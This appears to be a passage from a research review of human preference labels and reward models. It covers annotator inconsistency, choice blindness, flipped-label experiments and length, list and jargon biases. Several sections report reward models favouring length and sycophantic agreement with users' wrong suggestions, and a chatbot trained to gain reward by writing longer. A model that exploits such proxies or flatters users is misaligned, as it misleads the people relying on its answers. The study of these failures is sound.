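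Filtering also has a smaller effect than the headline figures suggest. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less inconsistent halves of the annotators, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels from the whole group, panels from the less inconsistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the more inconsistent half reversed it on 11. If there were about 150 prompts, the reported 18.6% would match the two counts combined, and filtering out the more inconsistent half would have reversed about 11% of the verdicts.

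Even 11% would matter to a developer who uses the verdicts to decide what a chatbot should refuse. But the flips don't show which verdicts are right, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological variables explained little of the variation in the ratio, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different groups.

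### Inattention or richer noise models

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and label unambiguous items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with content and wording, whereas inattention should affect all items alike.

This reply is only partly convincing. Passing an occasional check doesn't show that someone read every item, and people may pay less attention to greetings than to political questions. Several of the paper's most striking non-attitudes also involve very clear items, including the greeting and the accurate answer about geocaching. Careless use of the slider would explain these at least as well as a lack of any preference would. Inattention is a weaker explanation for the reactor prompts, where the average rating changed with the wording,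 because random carelessness shouldn't consistently favour one version.

Another objection is that statistical models can already deal with inconsistency. The Bradley–Terry model allows for annotators who don't always make the same choice, and developers could also estimate a separate reliability for each annotator or an extra effect for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist and that training on a weak but real preference is often reasonable. They reply that the four types of response need different treatment, and that a single estimate of noise would hide the differences between them. They also say that the permissive bias among inconsistent annotators doesn't look like symmetric noise.

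The argument about permissive bias is not very strong because it relies on the inconsistency ratio, but the argument about treatment is better. Suppose one annotator flips a coin between two answers, while another always chooses A when the instructions ask for "helpful" answers and B when they ask for answers that "assist the user". If each wording is used equally often, both annotators choose A half the time, and a reward model that ignores the wording scores the two answers equally in both cases. Better instructions could fix only the second annotator's inconsistency.

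A richer model could distinguish the two if someone had varied and recorded the wording, which the framing test also requires. Neither side of the dispute over noise models can identify the source of the inconsistency from one label per item, so the dispute is smaller than it appears.

A developer could collect the missing evidence for pairwise labels fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, in a different session where possible and with at least 20 items in between. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at \$0.50 a label, and repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments and \$250 to a \$5,000 budget. If agreement were 80%, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points overall and 8 points for each annotator, compared with 11 points for the 75 comparisons in the memory study. The retest would show how often annotators change their own labels,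 but not whether they would notice if someone else had changed one.

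## Do annotators notice when their recorded choice is switched?

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that the choice attributed to you is not the one you made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced the term in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). In their experiment, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

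Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) immediately, and no more than 26% when including those they identified in an interview afterwards. They didn't notice switches more often when the two faces looked less alike, but they did somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose.

Most participants readily explained a choice they hadn't made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had. Others clearly described the face they had originally chosen. One, for example, cited a smile while looking at the solemn face. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

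The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, reports a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted or smelled two kinds of jam or tea and chose their favourite. When they sampled their choice again, they were secretly given the other one. They detected no more than a third of the switches.

### Switching preference labels

A 2026 experiment adapted this design to chatbot answers. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, displayed side by side, and selected the better answer in each pair. After ten of these choices, a new page showed only one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. This page showed the chosen answer six times and the rejected answer four times. It had no A or B label.

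Participants explicitly objected on 18 of the 200 switched trials, so 91% of the switches count as undetected, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. That interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats all 200 trials as independent, although each person contributed four.

Language models sorted the written reasons by content, with a manual check:

| What the written reason contained | Switched trials | Share |
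|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The 69 reasons based on the original answer make the headline figure harder to interpret. One participant praised an answer for its detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the answer she had chosen but not of the one on the page. She hadn't adopted the substituted answer as her own. She may have noticed the switch and ignored it, or she may have written her reason from memory without rereading the page, in which case she had no chance to notice.

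The 91% figure therefore depends on what counts as detection. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025), which challenges the usual reading of these experiments, counts a clear reference to the original choice as a report of the switch. By that rule, up to 87 of the 200 switches would count as reported, and the undetected share could fall to 56.5%.

The 42 reasons based on the substituted answer are the best evidence of choice blindness. In one, a participant praised a clear list of steps that only the substituted answer contained. General praise such as "Good response. I like it" doesn't reveal which answer the participant had in mind.

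### Memory, trust and silence

To notice a switch, participants had to compare the text on the page with their memory of two answers to the same prompt. Some pairs may have been easy to confuse, because the two texts only had to differ by more than about a tenth of their length to be selected. The paper acknowledges that professional labelling platforms often keep both answers in view. An annotator using such a platform could notice a switch by remembering which side she had clicked.

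People seem to rely on such cues. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action. The justification page left out the A and B labels, which removed this kind of cue. In a similar test of fifteen AI judges, some that had almost always caught a false account of their choice accepted it more than half the time once their earlier reasoning was no longer in view.

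Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale. They then showed each person three of those ratings altered by three points. Participants missed 157 of the 264 alterations, or 59.5%. (The abstract gives the share missed as nearly 41%, which is actually the share detected.)

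When participants later learned that some ratings had been altered, they gave their exact original rating on 42.7% of the trials where they had missed the alteration and 52.3% of those where they had noticed it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but its margin of error is about 12 points, so poorer memory could still explain some of the misses. Participants rarely gave the altered rating (2.7% of trials) and were usually within a point of their original one (84.5%). They may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings, but if so, they mostly reached nearly the same judgment.

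*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. A web page that states which answer a participant selected may seem quite reliable, and a participant who remembers otherwise might assume she misclicked. The crowdworkers in the labelling experiment also needed an approval rate of at least 95% to take part, which gave them some reason not to dispute the recorded choice.

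Other participants may notice a switch without mentioning it. In two computer experiments, Grassi and colleagues switched eight of each participant's 30 choices, then asked participants to identify the switched pairs.

| Pictures | Participants | Switches reported at the time | Unreported switches identified later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 41 | 56% | 115 of 138 (83%) |
| Black-and-white faces | 23 | 60% | 20 of 68 (29%) |

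They combine the two experiments to estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the unreported switches. But the results for faces and colour photographs differ greatly, and the faces, which are closer to the original experiment, support the criticism much less strongly. Identifying a switch later also doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time. A participant who has just learned about the switches could identify the affected pairs by remembering which picture she preferred and which one she had to explain.

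Better evidence comes from what participants said before they learned about the switches. In the experiment with colour photographs, 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures when asked whether they had noticed anything special. Of the ten participants who had not commented on any switch, nine said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. So participants who praised the substituted chatbot answer may also have known that it wasn't the one they had chosen. Participants' pupils also widened more on switched trials, whether or not they reported the switch, which suggests surprise but can't show that they knew what caused it.

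The 91% is therefore best understood as the share of switches that participants didn't explicitly report, on a page that made checking difficult. They could have noticed considerably more switches than they reported.

### Missing a switch and having a preference

Someone can miss a switch and still prefer the answer they chose. In the memory study, people repeated their choice on 68% of comparisons after three days, compared with about half if they had no preference. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the switches immediately if asked to look for them. Choice blindness experiments test how closely people monitor the outcome of a choice when they have no reason to be suspicious.

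The experiment fits the idea of constructed preferences. If a participant can write a plausible reason for choosing an answer she rejected, her written reason is weak evidence of what determined her choice. This limits how much a developer can learn about label quality by asking annotators for explanations. An annotator also may not report a label reversed by a misclick or a software fault, even if the developer shows it to her again.

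The 91% figure isn't an error rate for preference labels, because the switches happened after participants had clicked, and ordinary labelling software records the click. The same paper separately examines how much damage reversed labels would do, by training reward models on them.

### Training on flipped labels

The training experiment trained two Bradley–Terry reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. One was built on DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma 2, which has 2 billion. Before training, the "chosen" and "rejected" answers were swapped in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

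The margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen test answer above the rejected one. It halved at an estimated 16.3% flipped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen answer gets the higher score, changed little at low flip rates. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%.

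The earlier calculation for position bias explains why the two measures behave so differently. Flipping 20% of labels at random weakens a preference exactly as much as letting position decide 40% of them when the answers are shown in random order, so a score gap of 1.0 again shrinks to 0.57. The better answer still wins most comparisons at any flip rate below 50%, so a model with enough data would still rank it first. Accuracy depends only on that ranking, not on the size of the gap.

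By the same calculation, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would lose half its margin by the time 25% of the labels were flipped. Gemma's 32.6% is above that limit, so the calculation alone can't explain it. Gemma's figure may not reflect a real tolerance for wrong labels, because it comes from a curve fitted to five flip rates and each model made only one pass through its training data.

Developers can partly offset a smaller margin by weakening the penalty on drift, but the ranking can also change while accuracy stays stable. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked the two responses differently on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these rankings might have changed anyway if the model had been retrained on clean labels with a different random seed.

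The paper also used the reward models to pick the best of several sampled answers, then scored the picks with a separate reference model. Selection with clean labels improved the average score by 0.335. With half the labels flipped, selection was essentially no better than picking at random, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising. This is expected, since those labels no longer carry any information about which answer is better.

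The flips also came on top of any errors already in HH-RLHF. Researchers and annotators agree on about 63% of its comparisons, and the paper infers from this that the existing error rate is 10% to 15%. The calculation used earlier for repeated labels gives nearly 25%, assuming that researchers and annotators are equally error-prone and that every disagreement is an error. Some disagreements reflect different tastes, so the true error rate could be lower.

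Random flips are also only a rough model of human mistakes, which are probably concentrated in choices between similarly good options. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants were less likely to report a switch when they had been less confident in their choice.

### Why a model might fall back on length

Flipped labels also strengthened the link between an answer's length and its score. The Pearson correlation was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% flipped, and 0.29 with 30% flipped. With half the labels flipped, it dropped to 0.15 as the scores moved close together, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, reached its highest value of 0.39.

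At moderate flip rates, the correlation between length and score probably rises because length is easy to learn. Almost every pair differs in length, so a model can estimate its effect even from noisy labels. Subtle factual errors appear in few pairs and take many forms, so noise can easily obscure them. If noise weakens what the model learns about accuracy more than what it learns about length, length will account for a larger share of the differences in score. Even so, length statistically accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores (a correlation of 0.29), up from under 3% with the original labels.

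When half the labels are flipped, longer answers win about as often as shorter ones, so the model can't learn from the labels to prefer length. The best it could do is give every answer the same score, but training leaves small differences that depend on the model's starting weights and on accidental patterns in the labels. A pretrained language model's internal representation of a text probably varies a good deal with the text's length, so even arbitrary differences in score can correlate with length. The rank correlation between score and length can then be high even though the differences in score are tiny.

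But chance could favour short answers as easily as long ones, so if the model scored longer answers higher in every training run, something more systematic must be involved, perhaps how the pretrained model represents long texts. A reward model's preference for long answers can come partly from noise and partly from the model itself, and needn't match how much annotators care about length.

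## Do reward models rely on presentation more than annotators do?

To compare a reward model's reliance on presentation with people's, researchers have to show both the same counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features:

- *Length*: the answer uses more words.
- *Structure*: it uses lists or numbered points instead of prose.
- *Jargon*: it uses technical terms that the reader doesn't need.
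- *Sycophancy*: it agrees with the user and echoes their opinion.
- *Vagueness*: it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

The first three are mostly presentation. Vagueness is closer to content, because a vague rewrite removes specific claims. Sycophancy can be either, since a compliment is presentation but agreeing with a mistaken opinion is content.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

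GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one twice, first to exaggerate the feature being tested and then to remove it. The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The questions used to test vagueness were about research on language technology.

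For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. They could declare a tie, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness because the questions required expertise. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs.

For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be a reward model's score for the exaggerated version minus its score for the other one. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the judges preferred the exaggerated version and 0 if they preferred the other. Writing $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't,

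$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|.$$

Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model's preference differs from the human majority's. The human skew is the average of $h_i$. An ideal model would match this skew, even where it is far from 50%.

| Feature | Human skew | Reward models' average skew | Average miscalibration |
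|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 89% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | much lower than the models' | about 61% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower than people's | 40.6% |

The length result is the clearest evidence that reward models rely on presentation in a way that people don't. The models chose the longer version in three-fifths of pairs, while people chose it in about a third. The human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, well below the 26-point gap between people and models. People's preference for the shorter version also supports the earlier conclusion that they value information but not padding.

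People clearly disliked jargon, but the reward models were nearly neutral on it. The models failed to penalise jargon, but they didn't favour it.

Lists are the exception, since these models don't appear to overvalue them. People and models both chose the structured version nearly every time. This is also the most direct evidence so far that people like lists for their own sake, but two details weaken it. The researchers told crowdworkers to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which may have made them care more about lists than ordinary annotators do. Also, where the appendix should give GPT-4o's instruction for removing structure, it repeats the sycophancy test's instruction to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error in the paper. If the researchers did use that instruction, the second version may have kept its lists, and the 89% would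 measure something other than a preference for lists.

The vagueness result has a similar complication. In the paper's example, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points ("Data Utilization", "Technological Approaches" and so on). Since the models chose structured versions 89.5% of the time, some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists. The human judges still preferred the specific answer, but they were also the people testing the hypothesis.

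### What the averages hide

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices. If one version in each pair has the feature, the other lacks it, and their order is random, this correlation equals twice the skew minus one. People would then have chosen the exaggerated version 44% of the time on average, and the reward model 68%.

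Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs. The human average is also small partly because people's strong liking for lists offsets their dislike of jargon and extra length, so it doesn't show that people are nearly indifferent to these features.

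The average miscalibration of 39.4% is harder to interpret than the skews because the judges often disagreed. Based on the published agreement rates, all three judges agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs that had a majority verdict, but only about 16% of the length pairs. Three judges choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time, or less often if they sometimes declared a tie.

Suppose each judge chose the shorter version with probability 0.61 on every pair. The majority of a three-judge panel would then choose it about 66% of the time, as in the study, and a second panel of three would disagree with the first on about 45% of pairs. The reward models' miscalibration on length was no worse than that rate of disagreement. For length, the difference in skew is therefore much better evidence of a problem than the miscalibration.

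Most of the agreement between people and models on lists comes from both choosing the list almost every time. If each chose it 89.5% of the time but ignored the details of each pair, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs. They actually disagreed on 12.6%. On jargon, two unrelated sets of choices with skews of 20.9% and 47.5% would disagree on about 48% of pairs. People and models disagreed on over 50%, so there is no sign that the models' choices tracked *which* technical answers people found acceptable.

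The researchers also tested three commercial chatbots as judges. The chatbots chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so the reward models' lack of a strong preference for sycophancy doesn't extend to AI judges in general.

### Who labelled the training data?

To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one response had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. They attribute these choices to human annotators and conclude that training may have amplified subtle patterns in human labels.

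Most of the labels in the Skywork collection weren't human, however. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where each part came from:

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Magpie datasets | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | People, with pairs formed by a rule |

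At most 17% of the labels come from people. Even that figure is generous, because it includes WildGuardMix, a safety dataset in which a fixed rule determined the winner. Under that rule, a refusal beats a compliant answer if the request is harmful and loses to it if the request is harmless. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs, under 9% of the total, are based on people's judgments of helpfulness, and those annotators scored responses instead of choosing between them.

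The four reward models used version 0.2 of the collection, whose composition may differ somewhat from this breakdown. But human labels could make up half of version 0.2 only if the developers had removed about 54,000 of the 68,000 machine-labelled pairs.

The 65.5% therefore can't be taken as a measure of human preference. The kettle example in the first section used it as if human annotators had labelled the pairs. The arithmetic is the same whoever labelled them, but the effect among human annotators could be quite different in size. The figure may not even reflect a reward model's preference for lists, since ArmoRM showed almost none when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Better answers in the Magpie datasets may simply have contained more lists.

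This undermines the claim that the reward models amplified a skew in *human* labels, since they learned mostly from another reward model. Testing that claim requires a reward model trained on labels from people. The source of the training labels doesn't affect the comparison on counterfactual pairs, because people made new judgments of those pairs.

### How a small skew in labels can grow

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of these comparisons. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72.

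A reward model can reach such a high correlation without giving length more weight than the labels support. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 55.7% implies a score gap of only about 0.23 in favour of the longer answer. How often the longer answer gets the higher score then depends on what else the model has learned. Suppose everything else about two answers adds a further difference to their scores, which varies from pair to pair with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. If these differences follow a normal distribution, the results are roughly as follows:

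| Standard deviation $s$ | Longer answer scores higher | Correlation between being longer and score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 59% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.42 |
| 0.22 | 85% | 0.72 |

Length has the same weight in every row. In the last row, the model has learned so little about other differences between answers that a slight advantage for length usually decides the comparison. A model that had learned only about length would always choose the longer answer. Annotators with the same average preference for length would still often choose the shorter answer, because they also respond to qualities the model has not learned.

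The WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little besides length. It predicted 61.5% of the human choices, only about 6 points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%. Balancing also shrank the dataset, which may explain some of the drop.

They also tracked the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed close to zero. When the model strongly favored the chosen answer, that answer was usually the longer one, and most of the model's confident mistakes were on pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. This would be expected if length is easier to learn than other kinds of quality. As discussed in the previous section, label noise can increase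 the reliance on length, and the earlier experiment with implanted formatting preferences shows that a few hundred consistent pairs can be enough to teach a model a simple feature.

A reward model can also apply a useful pattern where the reason for it is missing, as in the earlier example of lists that help on only some prompts. If annotators prefer longer answers because they contain more information, rewarding length works as well as rewarding information until someone pads an answer. This could explain why people in the counterfactual test usually chose the shorter version while the reward models usually chose the longer one. People may never have preferred padding, so the models needn't have exaggerated a human preference for it.

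Training the chatbot amplifies the skew again, as in the kettle example. Singhal and colleagues normally set the drift penalty $\tau$ to 0.04. At the exact optimum, a reward gap of 0.23 then multiplies the odds of a longer answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 310. A chatbot that at first chose a short and a long version equally often would end up choosing the long one 99.7% of the time. Singhal and colleagues also tried tripling the penalty, which would reduce the multiplier to about 7 and the share to about 87%.

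An answer can always be made longer, whereas a list is either present or absent. If the reward model's score keeps rising with length, training can make the chatbot's answers longer than those annotators usually saw. In the WebGPT experiment, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230, while answers in the preference data averaged 169.

### Training a chatbot on length alone

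Singhal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other datasets, Stack and RLCD. The preferences in Stack are inferred from upvotes on technical answers, and those in RLCD are synthetic preferences about conversations, so only WebGPT has labels from annotators. With all three datasets, training made answers longer and raised their scores.

To find how much of the higher score came from length, the researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is less reliable because the WebGPT answers before and after training barely overlapped in length, but the share was still only 15% with the larger drift penalty, where the lengths overlapped more.

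They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For another comparison, the researchers sampled eight answers from the original chatbot and kept the longest. The table shows how often each method beat the original chatbot, with average length in brackets.

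| Data | Learned reward model | Length formula | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

Each test used 500 prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. In this evaluation, training on a reward model was not detectably better than training on a target length.

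The judges were language models simulating annotators, and they may have favoured longer answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the length formula's answers won more often than the longest of eight answers, despite being shorter. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty made the difference by discouraging repetitive filler, which leads the chatbot to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

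The experiment therefore shows that these reward models added little that the judges could detect beyond what a chatbot can gain by writing somewhat more. It doesn't show that quality is just length, or that the human labels contained no information beyond length. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters.

### Retraining on pairs where the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to exaggerate that feature in the rejected response. They trained the models to score the original chosen response above the rewritten one. They needed only 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data realistic.

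Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results differed between features:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
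| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It rose for structure and sycophancy, but both intervals include zero, so the increases could be due to chance. The interval for length also includes zero.

One would expect the method to fail on structure and sycophancy, because it always trains the model to prefer responses without the feature. That helps when the model favors a feature more than people do. But the models already chose lists as often as people did and sycophantic answers slightly less often, so the extra training moved them away from human preferences.

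The added pairs also don't isolate the feature. The chosen response was already better than the rejected one, so a model can rank the new pair correctly on content alone, without learning anything about jargon or padding. Pairing a response with an exaggerated copy of itself would isolate the feature, and asking people which version they prefer would avoid penalising features they like.

The researchers also retrained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, while RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. The models still chose the longer version more often than people did.

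### Length in 2026 reward models

Length bias is much weaker in newer reward models than it was in 2023, and in some tests it has reversed. *One Bias After Another* examines five models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family (built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B), one from the Allen Institute for AI (built on Llama 3.1 8B), and an older OpenAssistant model (built on DeBERTa).

The researchers used school maths problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, a chatbot wrote a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, then expanded the correct one to about 477. A reward model unaffected by length would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer was the original or the expanded version.

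All five models failed this test to some degree. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was shorter, but chose the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several of the newer models instead chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers think this overcorrected for length. The retraining experiment had a similar problem with lists.

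The absolute correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 across the five models for 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, and 0.08 for answers to maths problems. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 0.72 from the WebGPT experiment, which used different prompts and chatbots, but a change in prompts seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The correlation between answer length and reward score is higher when answers to many prompts are pooled, at 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 for the Llama-based Skywork model. The same Skywork model penalises verbosity in maths, even though it tends to score longer answers higher overall. The pooled correlations may partly reflect cases where the longer answer was better.

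Reward models trained directly on people's preferences still depend on length. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used two datasets of human judgments about chatbot conversations, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs). They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They then calculated

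$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out}).$$

Suppose an annotator chose a one-word answer over a long one. A model that expects longer answers to win might give that choice a probability of 0.3 when the pair is held out and 0.8 after training on it, for a memorisation score of 0.5. If the annotator chose the long answer, the figures might be 0.85 and 0.9, for a score of only 0.05. (These probabilities are invented.)

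Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern in both datasets. The models predicted unseen choices well when people had preferred the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorise cases where people had preferred the simpler one. In PRISM, the preferred answer in the pairs that most needed memorising was often very short, sometimes a single word. The models also predicted that people would prefer compliant answers to refusals. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

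The researchers call this overgeneralisation because length affects predictions more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. This difference is good evidence that the models use length as a general rule, but weaker evidence that they rely on it *too much*. Any useful rule, even one that correct answers beat incorrect ones, would have exceptions that a model must memorise. A model also has less need for any rule on pairs it has memorised, so the influence of every general feature would tend to fall on those pairs. To show that the models overvalue length, the researchers would need to compare them with people on pairs that differ only in length. They also describe their results as associations, not causal estimates.

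Other findings concern how the datasets were built. The models fitted training pairs best when users had strongly preferred one answer. In PRISM, this partly follows from the training objective, which included the strength of the preference. In Community, the models did poorly on unseen choices from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

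### Chatbot style, option order and confidence

Reward models may also respond to the style of particular chatbots. In PRISM, where 21 chatbots wrote the answers, Verhoeven and colleagues found that knowing which chatbots had written a pair was the strongest predictor of how well the reward model would do on it. *One Bias After Another* measures style more directly, by calculating how likely each of ten language models was to produce a text compared with the others, and correlates this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model.

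These results suggest that a familiar style can raise or lower an answer's score, but differences in quality could partly explain them. If one chatbot writes better answers, texts that resemble its output will deserve higher scores on average. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the chatbots the reward models scored highest also tended to be the ones people preferred.

The order of options is harder to defend as a sign of quality. In *One Bias After Another*, the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question affected all five models, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. These reward models score each answer alone, so the effect can't simply be the annotators' position bias passed on through the labels. It more likely comes from the text the models learned from or from the underlying pretrained model.

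All five newer models also preferred the plain version of an answer to the hedged one, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each model's answer and checked whether the reward model favoured higher confidence when it had picked the right answer. The correlation ranged from almost zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model.

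Agreement with the user produced some of the largest errors. The researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred an answer that agreed with the user in 24% of cases at best (the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B) and 63% at worst (DeBERTa). In the counterfactual test, however, reward models favored sycophantic answers no more than people did. That test measured the effect of a more agreeable tone, whereas the wrong-suggestion test measured the effect of content, since agreeing with the user meant endorsing a false answer.

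*One Bias After Another* tests reward models against correct answers but doesn't compare them with people. Its hedging and agreement results therefore show that reward models make errors, but not that annotators would make fewer. People who can't easily check an answer may also mistake confidence for accuracy, as discussed in the section on hedging.

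## How much of the preference signal is presentation?

This question can refer to three different quantities:

- *Prediction:* how well presentation alone predicts which answer annotators chose.
- *Effect:* how often their choice would change if only the presentation changed.
- *Removal:* how much worse a reward model predicts their choices once its developer has removed the influence of presentation.

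How well a feature predicts the labels, how much changing it would change them, and how much accuracy a reward model would lose without it can differ widely. Suppose that longer answers in a dataset always contain more information, and that annotators care only about information. Length would then predict the labels as well as information does, but padding an answer would change no labels. Removing length would not reduce the reward model's accuracy if the model could recognise information directly. If it could only count words, it would have no way left to predict the labels.

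### Prediction as a share of the gain over chance

A coin flip predicts 50% of pairwise labels, so only accuracy above 50% counts as signal. In an invented dataset, length alone predicts 60% of the labels and the best achievable accuracy is 80%. Length then reaches a third of the possible gain over chance:

$$\frac{60-50}{80-50} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

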